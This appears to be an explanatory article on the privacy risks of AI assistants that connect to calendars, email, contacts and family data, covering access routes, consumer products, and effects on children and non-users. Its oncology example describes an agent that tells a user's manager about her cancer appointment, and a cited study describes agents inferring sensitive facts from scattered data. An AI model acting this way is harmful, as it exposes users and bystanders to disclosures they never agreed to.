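# Privacy risks of AI assistants that use calendars, contacts and family information

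## What personal AI assistants are and what they ask for

A personal AI assistant is a consumer product that answers requests made in everyday words by drawing on its user's own information, which may include a calendar, an inbox, an address book, photographs or messages from a child's school. It runs on a large language model, which is software that learns from very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. People use assistants to plan meals, keep track of school events, book appointments and answer email. Access to records that people made for other purposes makes these products useful, but it also creates the privacy risks. Many of those records describe someone other than the user.

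### Chatbots, assistants and agents

A chatbot that just replies to messages can use only what its model learned in training and what the user types. *Can AI Apps Help Carry the Mental Load for Moms?*, a blog post from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a mother who used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to plan a ten-day road trip for two small children and active grandparents. In an exchange like that, the user decides what to tell the company in each message.

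An assistant that reads personal data can use information that the user's request doesn't include. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a demonstration at Apple's developer conference in June 2026, where a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri fetched the match schedule from the internet and searched the user's message history for a mention of coconut cookies, although the request had not mentioned them. It then drafted an invitation with the recipe and prepared to send it to a group chat.

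An assistant that also takes actions, often while the user is away, is an agent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) makes action part of the definition of an advanced assistant, which it describes as software with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with that user's expectations. Meta's agent Muse fits this description. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate on a person's behalf. It keeps working after the person closes the app, and checks with the person before it sends an email or buys something. The family assistant from Norton, the security-software company, fills in a school's field-trip form and leaves the parent to sign it and pay a $25 fee.

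Agents and assistants get most of their information through connectors, which let them read or change data in other services. With Muse, for example, the user decides whether the email connector may only read messages or also send them. Products can store facts about the user from connectors and conversations in memory, then reuse them in later conversations. These can include details about other people. In one of Meta's examples, Muse recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations.

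Those friends are non-users, people whose information reaches an assistant through someone else. Children are often in the same position. Meta offers Muse only to people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), so details of a nine-year-old's swimming lessons can reach it only through an adult. *How it works*, from Fambot, a start-up that organises family life, lists sign-up steps that include giving the names, ages and schools of family members and connecting a Gmail account and a Google calendar. The software then identifies key contacts such as the children's teachers, who, like the children, have not signed up themselves.

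A default is the setting that applies if the user changes nothing. For example, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Meta may by default use the queries that people send to its models, though they can turn this off.

### The market at the end of 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), dated 7 December, announced its arrival in the EU. OpenAI presented its own agents, called dots, on 29 September. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting among their tasks. At first only subscribers to a $100-a-month plan could use them. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended them on 2 December to its $20 plan and to the European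 Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. It also names a similar product from a start-up called Instinct. Apple said in June that its rebuilt Siri would arrive in the autumn. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa are also competitors. Gabriel and colleagues count Google's Gemini models among the first advanced assistants, which appeared in late 2023, and treat Alexa as an example of the older, narrower kind.

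Smaller companies sell assistants designed only for families. About 1,000 families had signed up to Fambot before its public launch, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI wants to become your family’s chief of staff*. Fambot turns data from email, online calendars and WhatsApp into a daily digest. Ohai charges between $9.99 and $29.99 a month and scans emails, school district notices, sports apps and newsletters for dates. The business is precarious. In September 2026, *San Diego AI startup Ollie secures $7.5 million in seed funding* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that Ollie, which coordinated schedules, meals and payments by text message, had raised $7.5 million. Less than two months later, *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App* (Chen, 2026) reported that it would close on 6 November. Ollie had marketed itself on privacy, but its chief executive, Bill Lennon, blamed competition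 from rival assistants for the closure.

### Why usefulness and exposure rise together

Take an ordinary request: "find a time for the dentist after school". A parent could put it to a chatbot, but would first have to type in when school ends, which afternoons are taken and when the dentist is open. By then the parent has done most of the work. To answer from those eight words alone, an assistant needs roughly the following:

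- which child the parent means, which school the child attends, when the day ends and on which days it ends early;
- the child's other commitments, such as sports practice or a visit to a friend, which may bring in the names of other children and their parents;
- the parent's own calendar for those afternoons, including work meetings, and the other parent's calendar if either of them might drive;
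- the name, address and opening hours of the dental practice, and the date of the last check-up, probably from old emails or the address book;
- the addresses of home and school, to allow for travel.

To book the appointment, an agent will probably also need the child's full name and date of birth, a telephone number, perhaps an insurance number, and the ability to send an email or submit a form.

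Each item improves the answer. A day when school closes early is a good day for the dentist, but Fambot's founder, David Reich, told Fast Company Middle East that this kind of fact is buried at the bottom of a 12-page school newsletter. Without the other parent's calendar, the assistant may propose a time when nobody can drive. Partnership on AI therefore tells parents that a family assistant needs access to their lives to be effective.

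The output may be a single line, such as "Thursday at 4.15", but to produce it the software has read about several people in several places, including a good deal that the task did not require. To rule out Tuesday, it needed only the fact that the parent was busy between three and five, but an ordinary calendar entry also includes the reason, in this case an appointment with a therapist. Under the privacy law rule of data minimisation, a service should collect and keep only what its stated purpose needs. The rule is easy to apply to a single request about a dentist, but much harder to apply to a product whose stated purpose is to help with anything.

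Proactive features widen the gap. Everyday examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and noticing, without being asked in either case, that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. To do this, software must already have the bills and receipts and recheck them from time to time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) also describes tasks, added in August, that start automatically whenever a new Gmail message arrives. The dentist task could in principle need access for only a few seconds, but monitoring an inbox requires permanent access that covers future messages as well as existing ones.

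Apple's new Siri needs mail, photos, messages and calendar, which Sullivan describes as data that Apple spent years walling off. Each new capability adds to what the company's protections have to cover. However, an assistant does not become more useful in strict proportion to the data it exposes. Ten years of email add little to a request about next Thursday, and once the assistant has the dentist's telephone number, further searching exposes more data and helps no one. Every product on the market raises the question of how much exposure the service requires and how much is only a by-product of the way companies have built it.

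### What users say they gain

Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago surveyed 1,004 US parents in April 2026 for *AI and Parenting*. Of these parents, 81% had used AI for parenting tasks, and two in three said it had reduced their mental load (the work of anticipating, planning and remembering). The average reported time saving was 58 minutes a week. Nine in ten believed that AI makes parenting easier.

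The Lurie Children's survey is reasonable evidence that parents value AI, but weak evidence that they gain anything from giving it access to their accounts, because the questions were about AI in general. The most common uses were health or medical information (53%), meal planning or grocery lists (49%) and advice on behaviour (43%), and a parent can do all of these by typing into a chatbot, with no calendar or inbox connected. The hospital's note on method gives the respondents' sex and average age but not how it recruited them, and 65% were women. The survey is also the likely source of the two-in-three figure attributed only to "a survey" in an AI-generated summary above The Straits Times' *Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article on parents who use Ollie, Fambot and general chatbots.

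Evidence of the benefits of specialised family products comes mostly from individual accounts and company claims. One parent told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that an app saved her as much as five hours of planning a week. Another said Ollie improved her relationship with her husband by ending their daily texts about dinner. Ollie's chief executive said its meal planning saves one or two hours a week. None of these is a measurement, and the founders' figures are sales material. The benefit is still plausible. Reich says he receives 20 to 40 emails about his children every day, and a tool that finds the few that matter would clearly be useful.

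It is less clear who benefits. A 2025 survey of 416 employed parents found that those with more free time used AI more, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, which spoke to one of the two researchers. The researchers attributed this to trust, which includes having time to learn whether a tool works and feeling in control of it. If they are right, the parents with the most to do are the slowest to hand tasks to AI.

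Cooper (2026), a sociologist at Stanford, goes further in *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?* and doubts that the load will shrink at all. She cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that washing machines and vacuum cleaners increased housewives' work by raising the standard of cleanliness expected of them. In contrast, she also cites an estimate by the consulting firm PwC that AI support for unpaid household work could be worth $330 billion at 40% adoption. Neither source settles the question, because Cowan's finding is about other machines and the PwC figure is a projection. Cooper also observes that women often take the lead in their families' online communications. This bears directly on privacy because, if she is right, the inbox that a family connects to an assistant will often be the mother's, and it will hold the whole household's correspondence.

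### When a flow of information is appropriate

A permission screen settles only whether a product may read data such as the calendar, which leaves out much of what people care about in privacy. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed an alternative account called contextual integrity. Under this account, people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. A flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transmission (the terms on which it is shared). Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

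Suppose a woman has an appointment at a cancer clinic on Thursday at ten. She tells her husband, so that he can take the children to school, and enters "oncology, 10.00" in her calendar. Her manager then emails to propose a meeting at that time, and an AI agent with access to her calendar and email replies that she has an oncology appointment.

| Element | What she told her husband | What the agent told her manager |
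|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The agent, in her name |
| Recipient | Her husband | Her manager |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Time and nature of a medical appointment | The same |
| Condition of transmission | In confidence, so that he can take the children to school | None; the manager may keep it or pass it on |

The agent stayed within its permissions, since she had allowed it to read the calendar and send email. Its reply was true, and the appointment was not completely secret, because her husband and the clinic's staff already knew about it. Only the second and fifth rows show what went wrong. The agent could have answered the manager and respected the norm by writing "She is not free before noon."

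The theory also has difficulties. Norms differ between workplaces, and some people readily tell their managers about an illness. A new kind of recipient may have no settled norm at all. The calendar entry went to the company that runs the agent before the agent wrote to anyone, and the understanding between husband and wife never covered that. Gabriel and colleagues say research is still needed on, among other questions, which privacy norms are right for assistants that deal with people or other assistants, and how to build those norms into the software.

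The calendar entry "oncology, 10.00" gives a type of information and implies whom it is about. It does not record who may learn of the appointment or on what terms, because the woman wrote it for herself and had no reason to add that. If her husband copies it into his own calendar and connects that calendar to an assistant, the product then holds information about a non-user, with no record of what she asked of him.

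## How an assistant gets into calendars, contacts and email

An assistant can read a calendar entry such as "oncology, 10.00" only after someone gives it access. This usually happens through a sign-in grant, where the user approves a connector on a page run by the company that holds the account, such as Google or Microsoft. An assistant can also get some of the same information through phone permissions, address-book uploads, forwarded emails or a browser in which the user is already signed in. These routes differ in how much the user sees beforehand and how easily the user can end the access.

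### The sign-in grant

Most connectors rely on OAuth 2.0, a technical standard that lets a person give one company's software access to an account at another company without handing over the password. Suppose a parent wants a family assistant to read their Google Calendar. Google's guide for developers sets out the sequence, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The assistant's maker registers the product with Google and receives credentials that identify it.
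2. The parent presses "connect calendar", and the assistant sends their browser to a Google address. The request names one or more scopes, each of which is a defined set of powers, such as reading calendar events.
3. The parent signs in on Google's page and sees which permissions the assistant wants.
4. If the parent agrees to at least one, Google issues an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, along with a list of the scopes it covers.
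5. The assistant sends the token with every request for data. A token for Google Calendar does not open Google Contacts.
6. The access token expires after a limited time. To carry on, the assistant uses a longer-lived string, the refresh token, to obtain new ones.

Once the parent has agreed, an app with a refresh token may request data at any time, whether or not the parent is present. Google's old announcement to developers, *Upcoming changes to OAuth 2.0 endpoint*, called this "offline" access for that reason. An agent that watches an inbox overnight needs this kind of access.

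A refresh token normally has no fixed end date. It stops working if the user removes the app, if the app leaves it unused for six months or, where it covers Gmail, if the user changes their password. An assistant in daily use will therefore usually keep its access until someone withdraws it. However, Google tells users that they may be able to limit how long an app can access their data, and that it will notify them before such access ends. Apps have had no standard way to learn of such a limit. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft standard written at Google, proposes that the reply containing the token should also state when the user's authorisation expires.

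The consent screen gives the parent less choice than it may appear to. According to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, an app that asks for both Gmail and Calendar access gets a screen with a checkbox for each, so the user can grant one without the other. An app that asks for only one permission gets a screen without checkboxes, which the user can only accept or refuse. Even when there are checkboxes, each covers a whole permission, so the parent cannot use them to share the children's swimming lessons but withhold the medical appointments.

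The app's maker decides which scopes the app requests. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible and to request it only when the user needs the feature that depends on it. In Google's example, an app that can save events to a calendar should wait until the user presses "Add to Calendar". Google also discourages requesting several scopes at sign-in, because new users may not understand why the app needs them, but it makes an exception for scopes that are essential to the app's core functionality. The maker of a general-purpose assistant can plausibly claim that exception for almost any scope.

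### One appointment under different permissions

Google's *CalendarScopes* lists 17 scopes for the calendar alone, and they differ widely in the access they give. To compare them, suppose the woman with the appointment at the cancer clinic filled in her calendar entry completely. The entry is titled "oncology" and runs from ten until noon on Thursday. It gives the clinic's address and lists her husband as a guest. The notes include a question about her last scan, and the referral letter is attached.

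| Permission, in Google's words | What an assistant can learn | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| "View your availability in your calendars" | She is busy on Thursday from ten until noon | Nothing |
| "View events on all your calendars" | The title, the clinic's address, her husband's name and email address, whether he has accepted, the notes, and the letter's title and link | Nothing |
| "View and edit events on all your calendars" | The same | It can move, rewrite or delete the appointment |

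A still broader scope lets an app "see, edit, share, and permanently delete all the calendars you can access", so an assistant with this scope could share the whole calendar with another person.

The assistant needed only the narrowest permission to answer the manager who proposed a meeting at ten. Sanooei's *Google Calendar API Free Busy*, a guide from a company that sells calendar tools to developers, explains that Google's availability request returns only the start and end of each busy period, for up to 50 calendars at once. These times don't include the reason, place or guests, though a block at the same hour every Thursday still suggests a regular commitment.

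An assistant that can read events gets far more. The full list of fields in Google's *Events* includes:

- each guest's email address and, where available, name, with their reply to the invitation, any comment they added to it and the number of extra people they are bringing;
- up to 25 attachments;
- telephone numbers, PINs and passwords for joining a call;
- the building, floor and desk where the user is working that day;
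- for a birthday, a reference to that person's entry in the user's contacts;
- who created the event, when they did so and when it last changed.

Some of these fields only link to content stored elsewhere. An attachment appears as a title and a link, and a calendar token does not give access to the file in Google Drive, but a title such as "oncology referral" reveals most of the sensitive information. Google Calendar also has an event type for entries that come from Gmail, mostly travel and restaurant bookings, so a user who connects a calendar but refuses access to email may still share part of the inbox.

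"All your calendars" can include calendars that belong to other people. Google has separate scopes for calendars the user owns, but the commonly used ones cover any calendar the user can open. Sesame (2026), which makes a consumer assistant, tells users that its agents can view "shared calendars you have access to". If a husband shares his calendar with his wife, her approval alone is enough to give the assistant access to it.

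### Past entries as well as future ones

None of these permissions limits how far back an app can read. According to Google's *Events* reference, an app requesting a calendar's events can set an earliest and a latest date, but it doesn't have to. Without those dates, Google returns every entry, in batches of 250 by default and 2,500 at most. A family that makes 20 entries a week will have about 10,400 after ten years, which an app could collect in five requests.

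After that first reading, the app can ask for only the changes. Google gives it a marker with the last batch, and if the app sends the marker back later, it receives anything added or changed since then and notice of anything the user has deleted. This saves a great deal of traffic and makes it easy for a company to keep its own copy of a calendar up to date.

Google has chosen a narrower default for AI assistants. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a calendar tool that works through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. Unless the user asks about another period, the tool fetches events from the present moment to seven days ahead, so a question about next Thursday brings up no old appointments. This is sensible data minimisation, but the limit is in how the tool works, and the permission is as broad as before. If the user asks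 when they last saw the dentist, the assistant can search earlier years without a new grant. The tool also needs one of four scopes, all of which allow an app to read events in full, so a user who wants to grant access only to free or busy times cannot use it.

Google's setting for marking an event as private does not help here either. Someone with permission only to read the woman's calendar would see that a private event exists, but not its details. An assistant that she connects can see the details, because it can see everything in the calendar that she can.

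### What products ask for

Requests for email access vary a good deal. According to xAI's *Gmail Google Calendar*, the basic Gmail connection for its assistant, Grok, can search and read messages, and an organisation's administrators can later switch on tools that do more. One permission scope covers both writing drafts and moving messages to the bin, and sending messages requires another.

Perplexity makes an AI search engine and a browser called Comet. According to its help page, its connector for Gmail and Google Calendar requires permission to view and download the user's contacts, their organisation's directory, and "Other contacts", a list Google builds of people the user has dealt with but never saved. With the connector, Comet users can create events or send emails directly from the browser's assistant. An employee who connects a work account to arrange meetings therefore also gives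 Perplexity access to the staff directory, even though their colleagues had no part in the decision.

Some of this access has an ordinary purpose. An assistant needs Anna's address to act on "invite Anna", and Sesame gives this as its reason for searching contacts. Other permissions on Perplexity's list are harder to explain from the features described on the same page. The connector can query only the user's primary calendar, yet it requests permission to see the list of all subscribed calendars and to add and remove calendars. Perplexity's connector for Outlook.com, Microsoft's email service, requests permission to send mail as the user and on behalf of others, although its help page describes sending email from Perplexity and Comet as a future feature. The Outlook list also includes full access to contacts and a line about maintaining access to data, which is Microsoft's wording for the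 refresh token.

Broad permission requests show what a company could do, but they are weak evidence of what it does. Cronofy, a scheduling company, says it needs Google's broadest calendar scope for operations such as creating calendars. That scope also allows deleting calendars, so Google's permission screen warns users about it, but Cronofy says it has no code that can delete one. Similarly, Perplexity's list of requested permissions is not evidence that the company has downloaded any staff directory. Unused permissions still matter because anyone who steals the access token could use them, as could a later version of the product.

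Companies may also promise to use only part of the access that a broad permission gives them. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* states that its assistant, Claude, reads a user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive only when a request calls for it, and then retrieves only what it needs. Users can switch each connector on or off from the chat. Google's token doesn't enforce any of this, so users have to rely on Anthropic's design. Some programs ask the user before each use of a connector, but Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* notes that it is tempting to tick the box that always allows access.

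### Phone permissions and address-book upload

A phone app can get access to contacts and calendars without OAuth. The operating system shows the user a short prompt, and if the user agrees, the app can read the contacts or calendars on the phone. This may be more than the user expects, because many people have a personal account, a work account and a shared family calendar on the same phone. Recent iPhones let the user share only selected contacts, or let an app add calendar events without reading existing ones. Access generally lasts until the user turns it off in the phone's settings or deletes the app. It does not appear among the linked apps in a Google account, so a user who looks only there will miss it.

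An assistant with permission to read data on a phone may also send that data elsewhere. According to Google's help page for Google Assistant, its older voice assistant, the information the assistant uses from linked devices includes events, contacts and installed apps. If an account setting called Web & App Activity is on, Google saves the text of the user's requests to their account, along with related information from those devices. Contact and app information from devices have separate settings, which the user can turn off.

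In address-book upload, an app with permission to read contacts sends the whole list to the company at once. The company compares the phone numbers or email addresses with those of its account holders and tells the user which contacts are already members. Social networks and messaging services have used this technique for years to help new members find their friends.

OpenAI now also lets users connect their device contacts, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 4 June. It then uploads information from the address book, checks which contacts use its services, and notifies the user if any of the others sign up later. To send these notifications, OpenAI must keep some identifier, in plain or coded form, for people who have no account. The policy gives no separate retention period for uploaded contacts, though it links to another page about people who do not use the services.

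The feature is optional, and its stated purpose is to identify contacts who use OpenAI's services. To find every match, the company must compare the entire contact list, whereas an assistant that needs Anna's address could look up just that address. If the app relies on the phone's ordinary contacts permission, the user sees the same prompt for both purposes, and the operating system does not check afterwards which one the company pursued.

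### Forwarded email

Forwarding involves no permission screen. The user sends a message to the assistant's email address or adds that address to the recipients of a conversation. The assistant receives the message, any attachments, the names and addresses in it, and usually the earlier messages quoted underneath. For a single task, forwarding gives the assistant less access than any other route. A parent who forwards a school newsletter, for example, shares that newsletter but not the rest of the inbox.

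The assistant's access widens if the user sets up a rule that forwards messages to it automatically. The rule works until the user deletes it, and it appears in the email account's settings, not in the list of linked apps. If the user copies the assistant into a conversation, it also receives any later "reply all" messages. The other participants can see its address among the recipients, but they cannot see when the user forwards the conversation privately.

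An assistant that people reach by email may also require a sign-in grant. *Perplexity Email Assistant*, by the consultancy Gend, describes a product that people use by writing to an address at Perplexity or copying it in. To set it up, they must connect a Google or Outlook account and let the assistant read and manage it. After 14 days, Perplexity deletes email chains that the assistant sent or received, according to Gend. Someone who saw only the address in the copy line could not tell that the assistant also had access to the user's inbox.

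### A browser in which the user is already signed in

When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with each later request so that the person does not have to sign in again. An agent working in the same browser sends the same cookie, so the site will normally treat it as the user.

Permission scopes don't apply when an agent uses a signed-in browser. An agent that opens Google Calendar this way can read the full oncology entry and, if its maker lets it click and type, change it. Google doesn't show a list of permissions beforehand, and the page has no free-or-busy version. The agent can also reach sites that have no connector, such as a school's parent portal or a clinic's booking site. Any limits have to come from the agent's maker, such as Meta's rule that Muse checks with the user before it sends an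 email.

The route has some advantages for privacy. The agent reads the pages it opens instead of requesting ten years of events in bulk, and a user who is present can watch it work. However, Make Tech Easier's *AI Browsers Are a Security Nightmare*, a critical article on the first such products, lists reading all open tabs and indexing local files among their features. An agent that reads all open tabs may take in a page the user opened for another purpose. In its privacy policy, OpenAI says only that it may collect data from its browser, Atlas, according to the user's controls. Atlas users can delete their history or browse in incognito mode, which OpenAI describes as a way to keep browsing private from other people who use the device.

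Access lasts as long as the user stays signed in, which on many sites means weeks. Signing out of the site ends it. The browser may run on the company's computers, and it must if the agent keeps working after the user's device is off. The cookies that keep the user signed in are then stored on those computers, and signing out on a laptop may not affect them.

### Disconnecting and deleting

According to Google, a user can end a sign-in grant by opening the linked apps page of their Google account, selecting the app and removing its access. The app can then no longer read the account. Deleting the Google account also ends all such connections. Deleting the app from a phone leaves its access in place, because the refresh token is on the company's server.

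Removing an app's access does not delete information the app has already copied. Google cannot delete data held by another company, and it tells users they may need to ask that company to delete it. Google also warns that an app may save data on its own servers for a period set by its retention policy, and that people who work for the developer may look at the data.

An AI assistant can leave copies of a user's data in several places. Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* explains that the company stores what Claude retrieves on its own servers, with the chat in which the user asked for it. To remove this data, the user has to delete the chat as well as disconnect the account. Memory can add another copy. According to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, ChatGPT may use eligible information from connected Google apps for personalisation if the user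 has memory turned on, within limits specific to Google data. Users can delete conversations and saved memories, but must do so separately.

Suppose the woman with the clinic appointment asked an assistant in March to summarise her week, then disconnected her calendar in April. The assistant cannot see her May appointments, but the March summary, which includes the word "oncology", is still in her chat history. The assistant may also have saved a memory that she is having treatment. Her husband was a guest on the event, so Google also put a copy in his calendar. If he has connected that calendar to his own assistant, she cannot disconnect it through her own account.

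## How information about children, schools and other people comes in

An assistant can hold a detailed record of a nine-year-old's week, even though the child usually has no inbox to connect or address book to upload, because parents, teachers and other families have already written most of the details down. It can hold similar records about grandparents, babysitters and anyone else who appears in a family's messages.

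### How school material reaches an assistant

Schools still send some information home on paper. The Straits Times describes a five-year-old in Kansas City who could not borrow a library book because he had not returned the last one. His family had not realised that the due date changed from week to week, following a printed schedule he had brought home from kindergarten. His mother is one of the parents who used Ollie. A parent has to type or photograph such a schedule to get it into an assistant. Typing transfers only the dates, but a photograph may also include the teacher's name, the class and other children's turns.

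A school sends the same newsletter to every family, so most of it concerns other people, such as pupils who won prizes or a teacher who is going on leave. A parent who forwards it to an assistant to save one date shares all of that too. A shared family calendar contains entries by the other parent, and perhaps by a grandparent who does the Wednesday pick-up. A class contact list typically gives every family's names and telephone numbers. The families supplied them so that parents could arrange lifts and birthday parties.

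To fill in a school-trip form, an assistant may need a child's date of birth, doctor, allergies and medicines, along with two emergency contacts and the adults allowed to collect the child. It has to keep those details, or be able to find them again, to fill in the next form without asking. The emergency contacts are usually relatives or neighbours, who may not know that the parent uses an assistant.

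Family products combine several of these routes. Fambot takes in WhatsApp messages as well as email and calendars, and most messages in a class group come from other parents. Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?*, mainly a criticism of a rival assistant, also describes Norton's own Family Assistant. The company says it summarises emails from schools and activities, points out calendar clashes, fills in forms and makes bookings for family members. Before it submits a form, sends a message or books an appointment, it shows the parent what it plans to do and waits for approval. This helps catch mistakes, but it happens after the assistant has read the information, and the assistant asks only the parent, not the neighbour whose number is on the form.

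### An invented week

The following family is invented, for illustration. Joanna has an 11-year-old daughter, Ella, and has connected her calendar and inbox to an assistant. Her calendar for the week contains these entries:

- every weekday, 8.05: "Ella, number 14 bus, Mill Lane";
- Tuesday and Thursday, 10.00 to 18.00: "late shift";
- Tuesday, 7.45: "remind E: key";
- Wednesday, 16.30: "E, Dr Amin, children's clinic", repeating every three months;
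- Friday, 17.00: "E to Dan's", and Sunday, 18.00: "E back", both repeating every second week.

Three emails arrive. In its newsletter, Ashgrove School gives its address and says that lessons end at 15.15, except this Thursday, when the school closes at 13.00 for staff training. The school office thanks Joanna for Ella's spare test strips and cartons of juice. Another parent sends round the class contact list, which covers 27 families.

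Joanna would probably not mind if a colleague saw any one of these ordinary items, but someone who saw them all could infer things that nobody wrote down. The times below allow 20 minutes for each journey home.

| Conclusion | What it combines | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ella goes to Ashgrove School and waits at the Mill Lane stop at 8.05 each weekday | The bus entry and the newsletter | It is probably right |
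| She is at home alone from 15.35 to 18.20 on Tuesday, and from 13.20 to 18.20 on Thursday | School hours, Joanna's shifts and the key | A neighbour may sit with her |
| Her parents live apart, and she spends every second weekend with her father | The Friday and Sunday entries | Dan may be an uncle |
| She has diabetes | The regular clinic visits, the test strips and the juice | The clinic may be treating something else |

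The second row would be the most dangerous if the wrong person saw it, but it is also the most useful to Joanna. She bought the assistant to do things like notice the early closing and warn her that Ella would be alone for five hours on Thursday. To give that warning, it would have to combine the same entries.

Deleting one sensitive entry does not stop an assistant from drawing the same conclusion from other entries. If Joanna took the clinic visit out of her calendar, the email about test strips would still suggest diabetes. An error can also remain after the user deletes the entries that led to it. If the assistant guesses that Dan is Ella's father and stores this as a memory, it may treat the guess as a fact in later conversations, and Dan has no way to correct it.

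*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) explains how an AI agent with several tools combines harmless fragments from each and infers sensitive information that nobody disclosed. It attributes this to the way the agent is optimised, which rewards helpfulness more than it penalises intrusions on privacy. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Kim and Lee on the same problem among people who know each other. An agent with access to one person's messages, emails, calendar and documents could combine scattered details to infer sensitive facts about people close to that person.

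### Children who use assistants and children whom parents describe

When a child uses an assistant, the company can ask for the child's age, apply different settings and explain to the child what it collects. The child also has some control over what to say. But Ella has never opened the assistant that has information about her bus stop. The account belongs to Joanna, an adult, so an age check at sign-up would not detect Ella, and any privacy notice goes to Joanna.

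Chen and colleagues cite 2025 research by Zhang and others on families who share generative AI. Parents could see their children's prompts and chat histories, and some read through the histories, screened prompts or required the child to ask permission. This gave children less control over conversations that would otherwise have been personal. Proposed remedies include separate profiles, adjustable supervision and notifications about what a child has disclosed. Some of these would give parents more information about the child, which may be right for a seven-year-old but is much harder to justify for a 16-year-old asking about contraception.

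None of these remedies helps a child when a parent is the one sharing the information. Parents have good reasons to share it, and most of them know their children's interests better than any company does. But the parent's convenience can conflict with the child's privacy, and the child's view of such sharing changes with age. Joanna's assistant may keep a record of Ella's clinic visits that Ella, at 18, would rather nobody had. A later section covers how the law treats children's data separately.

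### Muse, Muse Charm and the age limit

Meta says Muse is for adults, but campaigners doubt that the age limit is enough to protect children. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, published in November 2026, reports warnings from AI experts and campaigners for children's online safety that Muse and its companion device, Muse Charm, create severe risks for children and teenagers. Meta markets Muse as a productivity assistant, but TechRadar says it looks more like a customisable toy and compares the Charm to a Tamagotchi, the electronic pet of the 1990s. Users can give their agent a name and an avatar, according to Axios.

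The White Hatter, a Canadian organisation that teaches online safety, wrote *Meta’s New AI “Muse Charm”* (September 2026) for parents. The piece raises questions about privacy, emotional attachment and whether young people are developmentally ready for a companion that they carry everywhere and that can see, hear, remember and respond.

The Charm was still a plan when both pieces appeared, but it is now on sale, as Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) announced on 3 December. It costs $299, including a year of mobile data, and Meta advertises reminders, price alerts and meeting notes. *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push* (Sunil, 2026) reports that it has cameras as well as voice controls. According to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse Charm*, it is currently available only in the United States and, like Muse, only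 to people aged 18 and over.

TechRadar's article refers to always-on microphones and ambient recording in these products, but according to Meta's product page, the owner reaches Muse on the Charm with one press. If listening begins only with a press, the Charm is less intrusive than the campaigners feared. Even so, the owner decides whether to record everyone in the room. A parent who uses it to take notes at a meeting with a teacher also records the teacher, including anything the teacher says about other pupils.

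The campaigners' warnings are predictions about a device that nobody could yet buy and an agent that was two months old, not evidence that either has harmed a child. Their concern about children as users is still plausible, because a small device with a cartoon face is likely to interest a child, whatever the terms say. How far the age limit addresses that concern depends on how well Meta enforces it. Enforcement would not keep out information about children, however, because many of the adults Meta admits are parents. Even if a perfect age check stopped Ella from using Muse, her timetable could still reach it through a parent.

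### Relatives, teachers and people within earshot

Researchers call it interdependent privacy when one person's privacy depends on what other people decide to share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea through social media. An outside app that someone installed on Facebook could also collect information about their friends. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data this way on people who had never taken its survey. Uploading a contact list likewise exposes everyone on it.

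The same overview distinguishes two sources of the risk. Some data, such as a group photograph or a shared appointment, directly concerns several people. Other data concerns one person but allows guesses about their relatives and friends, who tend to resemble them. Genetic information is the clearest case. If Joanna's email mentions that her mother and aunt have both had breast cancer, it also reveals something about the risk to her sister, who may never have told anyone about it.

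Kamleitner and Mitchell's 2019 framework, summarised by Hussain and colleagues, divides considerate sharing into three steps. The person must realise that they are sharing data, recognise that someone else has a stake in it, and then respect that stake. Franz and Benlian found in 2022 that people disclosed less about others when they were more aware of the consequences, which suggests that much of the problem is inattention rather than indifference. A prompt that appears when someone is about to upload a photograph may therefore help. A connector offers far fewer opportunities for such prompts. Joanna approved access to her inbox once, and she cannot consider the interests of people whose emails have yet to arrive.

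A teacher who writes to 27 families cannot tell which of them have connected their inboxes to an AI assistant. Fambot's software picks out teachers as key contacts, so over a school year it may receive a fairly complete record of the messages a teacher meant for one child's parents, including a remark about a sick day or an apology for a late reply.

Listening features also take in information from people who wrote nothing. In November 2026, a CNN reporter described letting Siri listen to conversations for weeks. *CNN: I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), from the US privacy group EPIC, quotes the article's central question of how to make an assistant that knows more about its user while still preserving privacy. Calli Schroeder, who directs EPIC's AI and human rights programme, told CNN that it may be impossible to do both. She was talking about the user, who chose the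 feature, but Siri also heard the user's friends, who may not have known about it.

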